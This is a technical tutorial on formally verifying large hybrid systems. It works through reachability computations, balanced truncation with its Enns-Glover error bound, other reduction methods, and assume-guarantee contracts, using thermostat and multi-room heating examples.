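# Model order reduction and assume-guarantee reasoning for verifying large hybrid systems

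## Hybrid systems and why their verification slows with dimension

A hybrid system's state evolves continuously within modes and can jump or switch between them. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature changes smoothly but follows a different equation each time the heater turns on or off. Flight controllers, medical devices and robots also combine physics with switching. Verifying such a system means proving that no permitted behaviour ever reaches a dangerous state. Simulation cannot prove this because it samples only some of the permitted behaviours.

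These proofs require a lot of computation as the number of continuous variables grows, and engineers have two main ways to make the problem smaller. Model order reduction replaces the model with one that has fewer variables and a proven bound on the error. Assume-guarantee reasoning splits the system into components and verifies each one under assumptions about the others.

### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

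The usual mathematical model of a hybrid system is the hybrid automaton, a graph whose nodes are the modes and whose edges are the possible switches. *HyTech* (Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, 1997), a paper describing an early verification tool, gives the example of a thermostat with one variable, the temperature $x$. In mode *on* the temperature changes at the rate $\dot x = -x + 5$ degrees per minute, and in mode *off* at the rate $\dot x = -x$. The heater is initially on, and the temperature starts at 2 degrees.

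Each edge carries a guard, the condition under which the switch may happen. Here the guard is $x = 3$ for turning the heater off and $x = 1$ for turning it on. An edge can also carry a reset, a rule that changes the variables when the switch happens. The thermostat's reset leaves the temperature unchanged, but a model with a timer might set the timer back to zero. Each mode also has an invariant, here $1 \le x \le 3$, which must hold for as long as the system stays in that mode. The invariant forces the switch, which the guard only permits. Under these equations, the room cools from 3 degrees to 1 in about 1.10 minutes, warms back up in about 0.69, and repeats the cycle.

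A state consists of the current mode and the values of all the continuous variables, and the state dimension $n$ is the number of these variables. Checking a requirement can take more variables than modeling the physics does. For example, Henzinger and colleagues ask whether the heater runs for less than two thirds of the first hour (it runs for about 39% of it). To express this requirement, they add a clock and a stopwatch, which raise the system's dimension from one to three.

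Most models also have inputs and outputs. An input $w(t)$ is a signal from outside, such as the weather, that is known only to stay within some set $W$. An output $y$ is a quantity that the requirement or another component depends on. When the equations have the form $\dot x = Ax + Bw$ and $y = Cx$, with constant matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, the model is a linear time-invariant system. A hybrid automaton can have a different linear system in each mode, as the thermostat does.

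### One step of a reachability computation

A safety requirement names the unsafe states, and the system is safe exactly when none of them is reachable. For a system without switching, the reachable set up to time $T$ is

$$\mathrm{Reach}_{[0,T]}(X_0) = \{\, \xi(t, x_0, w) \;:\; 0 \le t \le T,\; x_0 \in X_0,\; w(s) \in W \text{ for all } s \,\},$$

where $\xi(t, x_0, w)$ is the state at time $t$ after a start at $x_0$ under the input signal $w$. With switching, the set also includes everything that the system can attain through jumps.

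No algorithm can decide in general whether a hybrid automaton reaches a given state, even when every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*). Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. This method is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe. If the set does contain an unsafe state, the check is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the over-approximation may be too large.

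One step is easy to compute by hand. Suppose the thermostat is in mode *off* and a draught can push the temperature by up to 0.1 degrees per minute either way, so that $\dot x = -x + w$. The starting temperature is anywhere in $[2.9, 3]$, and the time step is 0.1 minutes. Without the draught, every temperature shrinks by the factor $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$, which takes the interval to $[2.624, 2.715]$. The draught can add or remove at most 0.01 during the step (a slight overestimate, which is safe), so after 0.1 minutes the temperature lies in $[2.614, 2.725]$. The smallest interval containing both the starting and ending intervals, $[2.614, 3]$, also covers the moments in between. Shrinking and widening that interval in the same way gives $[2.355, 2.725]$, which covers the next 0.1 minutes.

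For a linear system with many variables the step has the same form,

$$S_k = e^{A\tau} S_{k-1} \oplus V.$$

The matrix $e^{A\tau}$ advances a state by one time step $\tau$, and the set $V$ contains everything the inputs can add during that step. The Minkowski sum $\oplus$ adds every point of one set to every point of the other. For more general models, the first set $S_0$ must also be enlarged slightly, because trajectories can bulge outwards between the start and end of a step.

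When one of the sets touches a guard, the algorithm intersects it with the guard, applies the reset, and starts a new sequence under the equations of the new mode. It stops when every new set lies inside one it has already explored. That may never happen, so analysts often bound the time or the number of switches.

### What each extra variable costs

A grid with 10 cells per axis has $10^n$ cells in $n$ dimensions, which is a million for six variables and $10^{20}$ for twenty. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, describe this exponential growth as the familiar obstacle for methods that divide the state space into cells. Tracking the corners of a box slows the growth, but it is still exponential because a box has $2^n$ corners, which is about a million at $n = 20$ and about $10^{15}$ at $n = 50$. Han and Krogh (2004), in *Reachability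 Analysis of Hybrid Control Systems Using Reduced-Order Models*, worked with the corners of rotated boxes and counted roughly $n^2 2^{2n}$ arithmetic operations per step. They wrote that the tools of that time were limited to fewer than six to eight variables.

For linear dynamics, better descriptions of sets remove this growth. A zonotope is a centre $c$ plus a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$ called generators, and it contains every point $c + \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$ with each $\alpha_i$ between $-1$ and $1$. A box in 50 dimensions is a zonotope with 50 generators, so 2,550 numbers replace a list of $10^{15}$ corners. The algorithm applies a matrix by multiplying the centre and each generator by it, and forms a Minkowski sum by adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators. Another description is the support function $\rho(\ell) = \max_{x \in S} \ell^\top x$, which gives the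 furthest that the set $S$ extends in the direction $\ell$. To check a single inequality, such as "room 7 stays below 24 °C", the algorithm needs $\rho$ in only one direction.

Althoff and colleagues tabulate how the amount of computation grows with the number of variables, $n$. The entries below are for a square invertible matrix and sets described by about $n$ generators or directions.

| Description of the set | Apply a matrix | Minkowski sum | Intersection |
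|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope as a list of inequalities | $n^3$ | $2^n$ | immediate |
| Polytope as a list of corners | $n^2 2^n$ | exponential | faster than any polynomial |
| Zonotope | $n^3$ | $n$ | generally not a zonotope |
| Support function | $n^3$ | $n$ | no closed formula |

Zonotopes and support functions work well for linear systems without switching because these systems need little beyond matrices and Minkowski sums. Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* and verified a linear model with 578 variables in under three seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. Their method does not yet handle switching, and they expect the work after each switch to become a bottleneck.

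Guards make the computation difficult again because they require intersections. Cutting a zonotope with a guard generally leaves a set that is not a zonotope, so an exact computation must first convert the zonotope to a list of inequalities. A zonotope with $m$ generators in $n$ dimensions can need on the order of $m\binom{m}{n-1}$ inequalities (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2020, *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition*). For 20 generators in 10 dimensions, the binomial coefficient alone is 167,960. The number of sequences to track can also grow quickly, because a sequence of sets usually overlaps a guard for several time steps, and each overlapping set starts a new sequence in the next mode. If ten sets overlap at every switch, six switches produce a million sequences. Tools prevent this by merging the overlapping sets into one, but this makes the over-approximation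 looser in every later step.

When the equations are nonlinear, the effects of the initial state and the inputs no longer simply add up, and the reachable set at a given instant need not be convex, so a zonotope may fit it badly. A common remedy is to replace the equations with linear ones within each region of the state space and add a bound on the error. The error grows with the size of the region. Using smaller regions reduces it, but the number of regions grows exponentially with $n$.

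Dimension alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. Bogomolov and colleagues verified a switched oscillator with a chain of filters, 1,027 variables in all, in 509 seconds. Two algorithms of the established tool SpaceEx exceeded the 50,000-second limit on the same model, and even on a version with 515 variables. Bogomolov and colleagues' algorithm computes most sets in low-dimensional blocks, and its speed here depends on the model's guards and invariants constraining only three variables. On a five-variable spacecraft model whose constraints involve four or all five variables, the same algorithm was slower than SpaceEx.

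### From one room to a building

Now let the thermostat control one room among many. Fehnker and Ivančić, in *Benchmarks for Hybrid Systems Verification* (2004), introduced room heating as a test problem that can grow to any size; HSolver's *HEATING*, an instance for the verification tool of that name, has three rooms, two heaters and a demand that every room stay above 14 degrees. A convenient layout is a ring of $N$ rooms in which room $i$ exchanges heat with rooms $i-1$ and $i+1$:

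$$\dot T_i = \alpha \big[(T_{i-1} - T_i) + (T_{i+1} - T_i)\big] + \beta (T_e - T_i) + \gamma\, q_i\, (T_h - T_i).$$

Here $T_e$ is the outdoor temperature, $T_h$ is the heater temperature, and $q_i$ is 1 when the heater in room $i$ is on and 0 when it is off. The values $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$ per hour, and the safe range of 16 to 24 °C, come from a five-room example in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026). The heater term follows *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025), with $T_h = 50$ and $T_e = -1$. Setting $\gamma = 0.02$ keeps that paper's two-to-one ratio of heater to outdoor coefficients. Suppose each thermostat turns its heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and all rooms start between those temperatures.

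The equations are linear within each mode, but the building has $N$ continuous variables and, because each heater can be on or off, $2^N$ modes. That is 32 modes for five rooms and about $10^{15}$ for fifty. Even for three rooms with random noise, *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* reports 497 seconds to find a controller and a function that certifies its safety. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) compares several finite-state approximations of a multi-room model. The most precise approximation used the least memory when there were few rooms, but as the number of rooms grew, it used more than all but one of the others.

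### Fewer variables, or one room at a time

Althoff and colleagues observe that, even for linear systems, the standard methods typically cannot handle more than about 1,000 variables, and that researchers have mainly tried reduction and decomposition to verify larger systems.

Reduction works when some combinations of variables hardly matter. In the five-room ring with all heaters off, the average temperature decays towards the outdoor value at 0.01 per hour, so closing most of the gap takes about 100 hours. Differences between rooms decay at 0.148 per hour or faster, so they mostly disappear in under seven hours. A model that keeps the average and drops the differences might describe the slow behaviour well. How much can be dropped depends on the building. In a ring of fifty rooms, the slowest difference, between a warm side and the cool side opposite, decays at only 0.0116 per hour, almost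 as slowly as the average, so a reduced-order model has to keep it. Balanced truncation, the standard technique for linear models, selects the combinations to keep using matrices called Gramians, which measure how strongly inputs excite each combination and how strongly it affects the outputs.

A verification result for the reduced-order model applies to the building only if there is a bound on the peak error, the largest difference at any instant between the model's outputs and those of the full-order model. The bound must hold for every permitted initial state and input. Han and Krogh warn that verification is unsound without it, because the original system may violate a property that holds for the reduced one. Once the bound is known, the verifier can enlarge the computed reachable outputs by that amount and check the property again. If the reduced-order model keeps a room between 17.2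 and 22.9 °C and the error is at most 0.5 °C, the real temperature lies between 16.7 and 23.4 °C, inside the safe range. If the bound is 1.5 °C, the enlarged interval runs from 15.7 to 24.4 °C, which extends outside the safe range, so the check is inconclusive. Switching makes the error harder to bound, because a small error in temperature can change when a thermostat switches, after which the two models may be in different modes.

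Decomposition keeps the equations unchanged but analyses a single room. The room's interface, the signals through which it affects the others and is affected by them, consists of its own temperature and those of its neighbours. The assumption is that both neighbours stay between 16 and 24 °C. If the room falls to 16, its heater is on, and in the worst case both neighbours are also at 16. The temperature then changes at $0 - 0.17 + 0.68 = +0.51$ degrees per hour, back into the safe range. At 24 the heater is off, the neighbours cannot warm the room, and it loses 0.25 degrees per hour to the outdoors. The room is therefore guaranteed to stay between 16 and 24 °C as long as its neighbours do. Such a pair of assumption and guarantee is called a contract, and checking this one involved one variable and two modes, however many rooms the building has.

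The assumption has to be strong enough. If it guarantees only that the neighbours stay above 10 °C, the rate at the lower limit becomes $-1.2 - 0.17 + 0.68 = -0.69$ and the argument fails. The interface also has to include every variable through which the rooms affect each other. In STLmc's *Two Networked Thermostats*, a benchmark with two rooms that share a door, the control logic aims to run only one heater at a time, so each room depends on the other room's heater as well as its temperature.

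Repeated structure saves more work. *On Incremental Design of Large-Scale Networks of Nondeterministic Metric Finite State Systems* (2026) treats a ring of rooms in which room 1 follows a schedule of changing temperatures and all others hold 19 °C. Each controller uses only the temperatures of its own room and the two neighbouring rooms. By symmetry, three cases cover any number of rooms: room 1, the rooms beside it, and the rest.

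Checking each room separately verifies the building only if each room meets its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, the neighbours' guarantees imply that assumption, and the guarantees together imply the property wanted of the whole building. In a ring this reasoning is circular, since room 1 relies on room 2, room 2 on room 3, and so on until the last room relies on room 1. The argument still works here because temperatures change continuously. If any room left the safe range, there would be a first moment at which one did. All the other rooms would still be at or inside the limits, and under those conditions the departing room's temperature would be moving inwards, which is a contradiction. This proof depends on the order of events in time, because the statements "room 1 is safe if room 2 is" and "room 2 is safe if room 1 is" do not alone imply that either room is safe.

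## Balanced truncation of a linear model

Balanced truncation uses Gramians to rank combinations of the state variables in a linear time-invariant model, $\dot x = Ax + Bw$ and $y = Cx$, and deletes the lowest-ranked combinations. It requires $A$ to be stable, meaning every eigenvalue has a negative real part, so the state decays to zero when there is no input.

*A survey of model reduction by balanced truncation and some new results*, by Gugercin and Antoulas, credits the idea to Mullis and Roberts, and its introduction into control theory to Moore's *Principal component analysis in linear systems* (1981). Moore started from Rudolf Kalman's theory, which sorts directions in the state space into those that inputs can reach and those they cannot, and does the same for outputs. Moore objected that an arbitrarily small change in the model can alter the dimensions of these subspaces. For example,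 in the ring of five rooms with all heaters off and the outdoor temperature as the only input, the weather acts equally on every room, so it can change the average temperature but not the differences between rooms. If one room has slightly thinner walls, the weather can also produce small differences, so the number of reachable directions goes up even though the building behaves almost exactly as before. Balanced truncation avoids this problem by measuring how easy each direction is to reach.

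### What the two Gramians measure

The measurements are in two $n \times n$ matrices, the controllability Gramian $P$ and the observability Gramian $Q$:

$$P = \int_0^\infty e^{At}BB^\top e^{A^\top t}\,dt, \qquad Q = \int_0^\infty e^{A^\top t}C^\top C\, e^{At}\,dt.$$

The integrals converge because $A$ is stable. In practice nobody evaluates them, because $P$ and $Q$ are also the solutions of two linear matrix equations, the Lyapunov equations:

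$$AP + PA^\top + BB^\top = 0, \qquad A^\top Q + QA + C^\top C = 0.$$

Both Gramians describe energy, meaning the integral of a squared signal over time. Driving the system from rest to the state $x$ takes an input energy of at least $x^\top P^{-1} x$. If the input then stops, the output has energy $x^\top Q x$ as the state decays.

A model with two variables is small enough to work through by hand:

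$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -100 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both variables receive the same input, and the output is their sum. The first decays over about one unit of time and the second a hundred times faster. The Lyapunov equations give

$$P = Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.0099 \\ 0.0099 & 0.005 \end{pmatrix}.$$

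The two Gramians are equal here because $A$ is symmetric and $B = C^\top$. The diagonal entries of $Q$ are output energies. From the state $(1, 0)$ the output is $e^{-t}$, with energy 0.5, and from $(0, 1)$ it is $e^{-100t}$, with energy 0.005. The diagonal entries of $P^{-1}$ are the minimum input energies needed to reach these states, 2.08 for the first and 208 for the second, so the second state is also much harder to reach.

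### Balancing, then deleting

Neither Gramian can rank the states alone, because each depends on the units. If an engineer records a temperature in thousandths of a degree, its diagonal entry in $P$ grows by a factor of a million and its entry in $Q$ shrinks by the same factor. The eigenvalues of the product $PQ$ stay the same under this and every other change of coordinates. Their square roots are the Hankel singular values,

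$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i(PQ)}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n .$$

In the example they are 0.5002 and 0.0048.

Balancing means choosing coordinates in which both Gramians equal the same diagonal matrix, $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n)$. The standard recipe factors the Gramians as $P = SS^\top$ and $Q = RR^\top$, computes the singular value decomposition $S^\top R = U\Sigma V^\top$, and sets

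$$T = \Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top R^\top, \qquad T^{-1} = SU\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

The new state is $Tx$, and the matrices become $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$. Bringing the $i$-th balanced state to the value 1 takes an input energy of at least $1/\sigma_i$, and the output that follows has an energy of $\sigma_i$. The output energy is therefore at most a fraction $\sigma_i^2$ of the input energy, which is 25% for the first state of the example and 0.0023% for the second.

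The last step keeps the first $k$ balanced states and deletes the rest. With the balanced matrices in blocks,

$$TAT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{11} & A_{12} \\ A_{21} & A_{22} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad TB = \begin{pmatrix} B_1 \\ B_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad CT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} C_1 & C_2 \end{pmatrix},$$

the reduced-order model is $\dot z = A_{11}z + B_1 w$ with output $\hat y = C_1 z$.

For the example, balancing is just a rotation of the axes by 1.15 degrees. The first balanced state is $0.9998\,x_1 + 0.0200\,x_2$, and the full balanced model is

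$$TAT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.0396 & -1.9786 \\ -1.9786 & -99.9604 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad TB = (CT^{-1})^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0198 \\ 0.9798 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Deleting the second state leaves $\dot z = -1.0396\,z + 1.0198\,w$ and $\hat y = 1.0198\,z$. This model is close to the slow variable alone, but slightly faster and with a higher gain. If the input stays at 1, the original output settles at $1 + 1/100 = 1.01$ and the reduced output at $1.0198^2/1.0396 = 1.0400/1.0396 = 1.0004$. The steady-state error is 0.0096, which is exactly twice the deleted singular value.

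### The Enns-Glover bound

That factor of two comes from a general theorem, which Dale Enns and Keith Glover each proved in 1984. Let $G(s) = C(sI - A)^{-1}B$ be the transfer function of the original model and $G_k$ that of the reduced one. At $s = i\omega$ the transfer function gives the model's response to an input oscillating at the frequency $\omega$. The $\mathcal H_\infty$ norm is the largest gain over all frequencies, and it also equals the largest possible ratio between the size of the output and the size of the input when size means the square root of energy. If $\sigma_k$ is strictly greater than $\sigma_{k+1}$, the reduced-order model is stable and

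$$\|G - G_k\|_{\mathcal H_\infty} \;\le\; 2\,(\sigma_{k+1} + \dots + \sigma_n),$$

where a value that several deleted states share counts only once. Engineers can compute the right-hand side before they choose $k$, which lets them pick the smallest model that meets a given tolerance.

The customary proof compares the two transfer functions, as *Extended balancing of continuous LTI systems* (2020) notes, but there is also a short argument in terms of the states. Gosea, Petreczky and colleagues (2020), in *Model reduction of linear hybrid systems*, use it for models that switch, and with a single mode it runs as follows. Suppose the reduction deletes only the last balanced state $x_2$, with singular value $\beta$, and keeps the others, $x_1$. Let $d = (x_1 - z,\; x_2)$ and $s = (x_1 + z,\; x_2)$, so that the output error is $y - \hat y = CT^{-1}d$. Now follow the quantity

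$$V = d^\top \Sigma\, d + \beta^2\, s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s .$$

The Lyapunov equation for $Q$ shows that the first term changes at the rate $-|y - \hat y|^2 + 2\beta x_2 \delta$, where $\delta = A_{21}z + B_2 w$ is the push on the deleted state that the reduced-order model leaves out. The equation for $P$ shows that the second term changes at a rate of at most $4\beta^2|w|^2 - 2\beta x_2\delta$. The two terms in $\delta$ cancel because balancing gave $x_2$ the same weight $\beta$ in both Gramians. What remains is

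$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le 4\beta^2 |w|^2 - |y - \hat y|^2 .$$

$V$ is zero when both models start from rest, and it is never negative, so integrating over time shows that the energy of the error is at most $4\beta^2$ times the energy of the input. Taking the square root gives the factor $2\beta$.

The smaller model is itself balanced, with the remaining singular values on the diagonal, so the same step can delete the next state. In the worst case the errors of these steps add up, which gives the sum in the theorem. A single step can delete all states that share a singular value, because the cancellation works for all of them together, so a repeated value counts once in the sum. *Type II balanced truncation for deterministic bilinear control systems* (2017) uses the same step-by-step removal for models in which the input multiplies the state.

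The argument also works if the Lyapunov equations are relaxed to matrix inequalities, with "$= 0$" replaced by "$\le 0$". Gosea and colleagues need this relaxation for switching, but it is also useful for a single linear model. A numerical solver satisfies the equations only approximately, so a verifier can slightly enlarge the computed Gramians and then check the inequalities rigorously. The resulting bound is valid but a little larger.

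The error can equal the bound. Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2020), in *On the Tightness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound*, study models with one input and one output, where each singular value has a sign, plus or minus, that depends on the model's symmetry. They prove that the error equals the bound whenever all the deleted values have the same sign, and that it does so at zero frequency, meaning under a constant input. Deleting one state always satisfies this condition, and a model with $A = A^\top$ and $B = C^\top$ satisfies it however many states are deleted. In their four-state example, the singular values are 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the last two have the opposite sign to the first two. Deleting the last two gives an error of exactly 0.22, which equals the bound. Deleting the last three mixes the signs, so the errors partly cancel and the total error stays below the bound of 2.22.

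Whatever the reduction method, no stable model with $k$ states can have an error smaller than $\sigma_{k+1}$, according to *A survey of model reduction methods for large-scale systems* (Antoulas, Sorensen and Gugercin, 2006). For the two-variable model, no stable one-state replacement can therefore have an error below 0.0048, which is half the error of balanced truncation.

The theorem bounds the energy of the output error relative to the energy of the input. Safety depends on whether the output crosses a limit at any instant, and an error with very little energy can still contain a large, brief spike. A draught that never stops has infinite energy, so over unlimited time the theorem gives no finite bound on the error. The theorem also assumes that both models start from rest. In the five-room ring with the outdoor temperature as input and room 1 as output, the differences between rooms all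 have a singular value of zero, so a model containing only the average has an error bound of zero. But if room 1 starts at 21 °C and the others at 19 °C, the average is 19.4 °C, and the reduced-order model's output for room 1 is 1.6 °C too low from the start. *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) therefore bounds the error from the initial states separately from the error that the inputs cause.

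### Modal truncation, singular perturbation and Krylov methods

Other reduction methods use different criteria to choose what to keep. Their guarantees differ more than their performance on easy models.

Modal truncation keeps the eigenvectors of $A$ that decay most slowly. Benner, Breiten and Feng, in *Matrix Equations and Model Reduction*, give its error bound as

$$\|G - G_k\|_{\mathcal H_\infty} \le \frac{\|C_2\|\,\|B_2\|}{\min |\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda|},$$

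where $B_2$ and $C_2$ are the input and output gains of the deleted modes and the minimum runs over their eigenvalues. In the example, deleting the fast variable leaves an error of $1/(s+100)$. Its largest gain is 0.01, which equals the bound and is slightly worse than balanced truncation.

The weakness of modal truncation is that it ranks modes by $A$ alone. Suppose the input acts on the fast variable with a gain of 10, and the fast variable enters the output with a gain of 10. Under a constant input, the fast variable then contributes as much to the output as the slow one. Modal truncation still deletes it because it is fast, which causes an error of 1 out of a total gain of 2. The error bound is also 1, so it does reveal the problem. The Hankel singular values of the modified model are 0.599 and 0.401, so balanced truncation would show that neither state can be removed.

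Singular perturbation approximation starts from the balanced model and assumes that the weak states settle instantly. It sets $\dot x_2$ to zero, rather than $x_2$, then solves for $x_2$ and substitutes the result into the other equations. It has the same error bound as balanced truncation and also preserves stability, but the error occurs at different frequencies. For the example, the result is $\dot z = -1.0004\,z + 1.0004\,w$ and $\hat y = 1.0004\,z + 0.0096\,w$. The steady-state gain is exactly 1.01, and the error of 0.0096 appears at very high frequencies because the reduced output jumps as soon as the input does. An engineer who mostly cares about where a temperature settles would prefer this version.

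Krylov methods, also known as moment matching, choose a point $s_0$ and build a small model whose transfer function matches the original's value and first several derivatives there. With one input and one output, a two-sided Krylov method with $k$ states matches $2k$ of these quantities. The algorithms need little more than matrix-vector products, and Antoulas and colleagues estimate that they take about $k^2 n$ operations, compared with $n^3$ for balancing. The reduced model is accurate near $s_0$, but no general bound covers its error at other frequencies, and it can be unstable even when the original is stable.

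| Method | Guaranteed bound on the error | Reduced-order model stable? | Error on the two-variable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced truncation | twice the sum of deleted $\sigma_i$ | yes | 0.0096, at steady state |
| Singular perturbation | twice the sum of deleted $\sigma_i$ | yes | 0.0096, at high frequency |
| Modal truncation | gains of deleted modes over slowest deleted decay rate | yes | 0.0100, at steady state |
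| Krylov, matched at $s_0 = 0$ | none in general | not always | 0.0097, near $\omega = 12$ |

The gap in accuracy is wider on larger models. Antoulas and colleagues compared the methods on a 270-state model of an International Space Station module, which they reduced to 37 states. The error, relative to the $\mathcal H_\infty$ norm of the full model, was 0.07% for balanced truncation, 0.11% for singular perturbation and 4.5% for a Krylov method that matches at several points. They attribute the poor result to the choice of points, which the user had to make by trial and error. Two simpler Krylov algorithms at first produced unstable reduced models of a Los Angeles hospital building, and worked only after the researchers moved the matching point. Benner and colleagues describe a later algorithm, IRKA, that selects the points iteratively, but they call most such selection techniques more or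 less heuristic.

The same experiments show that the possible reduction depends heavily on the system. Antoulas and colleagues kept the states whose singular values exceeded about a thousandth of the largest. This reduced a heated plate model from 197 states to 5, a clamped beam model from 348 to 13, and the hospital building model from 48 to 31. The building's singular values decay slowly, and a better algorithm could do little about that because the lower limit $\sigma_{k+1}$ on the error applies to every algorithm.

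Krylov methods can have rigorous guarantees when they serve a narrower purpose. In *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017), Althoff used them to compute the product of $e^{At}$ with a vector $v$, which is the operation that advances the centre and generators of a zonotope. A subspace of dimension $k$ gives an error of at most

$$2\,\|v\|\,\frac{\|At\|^k\, e^{\|At\|}}{k!}.$$

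This formula is useless for a stiff structure such as the bridge in that paper, where $\|A\|$ is about $4.6 \times 10^8$, so Althoff uses a tighter bound that the program evaluates after building the subspace. The method handled several thousand variables with arbitrarily varying inputs. Unlike input-output reduction, it also recovers all the states. This matters in a power network, for example, where every voltage and frequency must stay within limits and a model that reproduces only a few outputs would leave most of the requirements unchecked.

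### Very large models

Balancing a model with $n$ states exactly takes on the order of $n^3$ operations and requires storing on the order of $n^2$ numbers. Zhang and Li (2024), in *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation*, mention circuit and structural models with up to millions of states. For a model with a million states, a single Gramian has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up eight terabytes in double precision.

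Large models usually have few inputs and outputs, so their Gramians are close to low-rank matrices. Solvers therefore compute a tall, thin factor $S$ with perhaps a hundred columns, such that $SS^\top$ approximates $P$, and a similar factor $R$ for $Q$. For a model with a million states, each factor takes under a gigabyte. Balancing needs only $S$, $R$ and the small matrix $S^\top R$, so there is no need to form the full Gramians.

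The Enns-Glover theorem assumes exact Gramians, which is a problem for verification. Zhang and Li point out that the classical bound does not strictly apply to models built from approximate Gramians, and they derive bounds that account for the errors in $P$ and $Q$. *Operator-ADI balanced truncation of delay differential systems* (2026) proves that, for equations with time delays, the reduced-order models converge to the exact balanced truncation as the iterative solver continues, and that they are stable from some iteration onwards. However, a safety proof needs an error bound that holds at the iteration where the solver stopped. Adding $2\sum\sigma_i$ from a low-rank computation to a reachable set, without accounting for the error in the Gramians, does not give a sound proof.

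### Unstable models

If $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, the corresponding state grows without limit, and the Gramian integrals diverge if the inputs affect that state and the state affects the outputs. The usual remedy is to split the model into unstable and stable parts, keep the unstable part exactly, and balance only the stable part. The difference between the full and reduced models then comes entirely from the stable part, so the Enns-Glover bound still applies to that difference.

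Balanced truncation works less well when the reduced-order model is used to design a controller. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) constructs a discrete-time model, reduces it by this method, and finds a feedback gain that stabilises the reduced-order model but leaves the original unstable. The controller's signals also excite the deleted states, which in turn affect the states the controller measures. The Enns-Glover bound compares the two models under the same input, but in a feedback loop a difference in output changes the next input. A small bound on the open-loop error therefore does not prove that the closed loop is stable. A verifier has to check the controller together with the original model or bound the error around the whole loop.

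## From a reduction error to a safety verdict

A verdict about a reduced-order model applies to the original only if someone can supply a number $\delta$ that the output error never exceeds. The Enns-Glover bound does not supply it, because it compares energies and assumes that both models start from rest. The standard approach is to run the two models side by side under the same input and treat the difference between their outputs as the output of one larger linear model with $n + k$ states:

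$$\dot x = Ax + Bw, \qquad \dot z = A_r z + B_r w, \qquad e = Cx - C_r z .$$

The reduced-order model starts at $z(0) = \Pi x(0)$, where $\Pi$ contains the first $k$ rows of the balancing matrix $T$. Everything here is linear, so the error is the sum of one part that depends only on the initial state and one that depends only on the input:

$$e(t) = c(t)\,x_0 + \int_0^t h(t-s)\,w(s)\,ds,$$

with $c(t) = Ce^{At} - C_r e^{A_r t}\Pi$ and $h(t) = Ce^{At}B - C_r e^{A_r t}B_r$. Han and Krogh bounded the two parts separately, and Tran and colleagues followed them in their 2016 paper on order-reduction abstractions.

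### Shrinking the safe set

Suppose each output $y_j$ has its own error bound $\delta_j$, and the safe set is a polytope, described by inequalities $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} y_j \le \beta_i$. The reduced-order model then has to satisfy the stricter inequalities

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\hat y_j \;\le\; \beta_i - \sum_j |\alpha_{ij}|\,\delta_j .$$

For example, suppose room 1 may be at most 3 °C warmer than room 2, and the error bounds for the two temperatures are 0.5 and 0.3 °C. The difference in the reduced-order model then has to stay below 2.2 °C. The absolute values are necessary because the two errors can have opposite signs, in which case they add up in the difference.

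Shrinking the safe set has the same effect as enlarging the reachable outputs, but doesn't require changing the reachability tool. For an ellipsoidal safe set, this means using a smaller radius.

If the reduced-order model fails the stricter test, the original may still be safe. An output that violates the safety requirement by more than the error bound would prove the original unsafe, but only if the reduced-order model can produce that output, which an over-approximation cannot establish. Tran and colleagues therefore add one state to the reduced-order model and try again, though this procedure may never reach a verdict.

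### The part of the error that inputs cause

If the input never exceeds $w_{\max}$ in size, its contribution to the error at time $t$ is at most

$$w_{\max}\int_0^t |h(s)|\,ds .$$

With one input and one output, this is the exact worst case. An adversary can attain it by matching the sign of the input at each moment to the sign of $h$.

In the two-variable model from the previous section, which balanced truncation reduced to one state, $h(t) = e^{-t} + e^{-100t} - 1.0400\,e^{-1.0396t}$. It starts at 0.96, turns negative at $t = 0.033$, and turns positive again at $t = 0.99$. Integrating its absolute value gives a peak error of 0.0354 for inputs of size at most 1. An input that stays at 1 for a long time, drops to $-1$ when 0.99 time units remain, and returns to 1 for the final 0.033 produces an error of this size. A constant input produces only 0.0096, which is also the Enns-Glover bound.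 Using that bound as a peak error would underestimate the real one by a factor of almost four.

There are also formulas that need only the Hankel singular values. Lam and Anderson (1992), in *L1 impulse response error bound for balanced truncation*, derived an easily computed bound on the integral of $|h|$ that an engineer can evaluate before reducing the model. Tran and colleagues use the bound

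$$2\,w_{\max}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}(2j-1)\,\sigma_j .$$

For the two-variable model this gives $2 \times 3 \times 0.0048 = 0.0288$, which is less than the error of 0.0354 that an input can cause, so the formula printed in their preprint is wrong. Han and Krogh cite the same textbook, by Obinata and Anderson, but print the sum with a factor of 4. That gives 0.0576, which covers the error.

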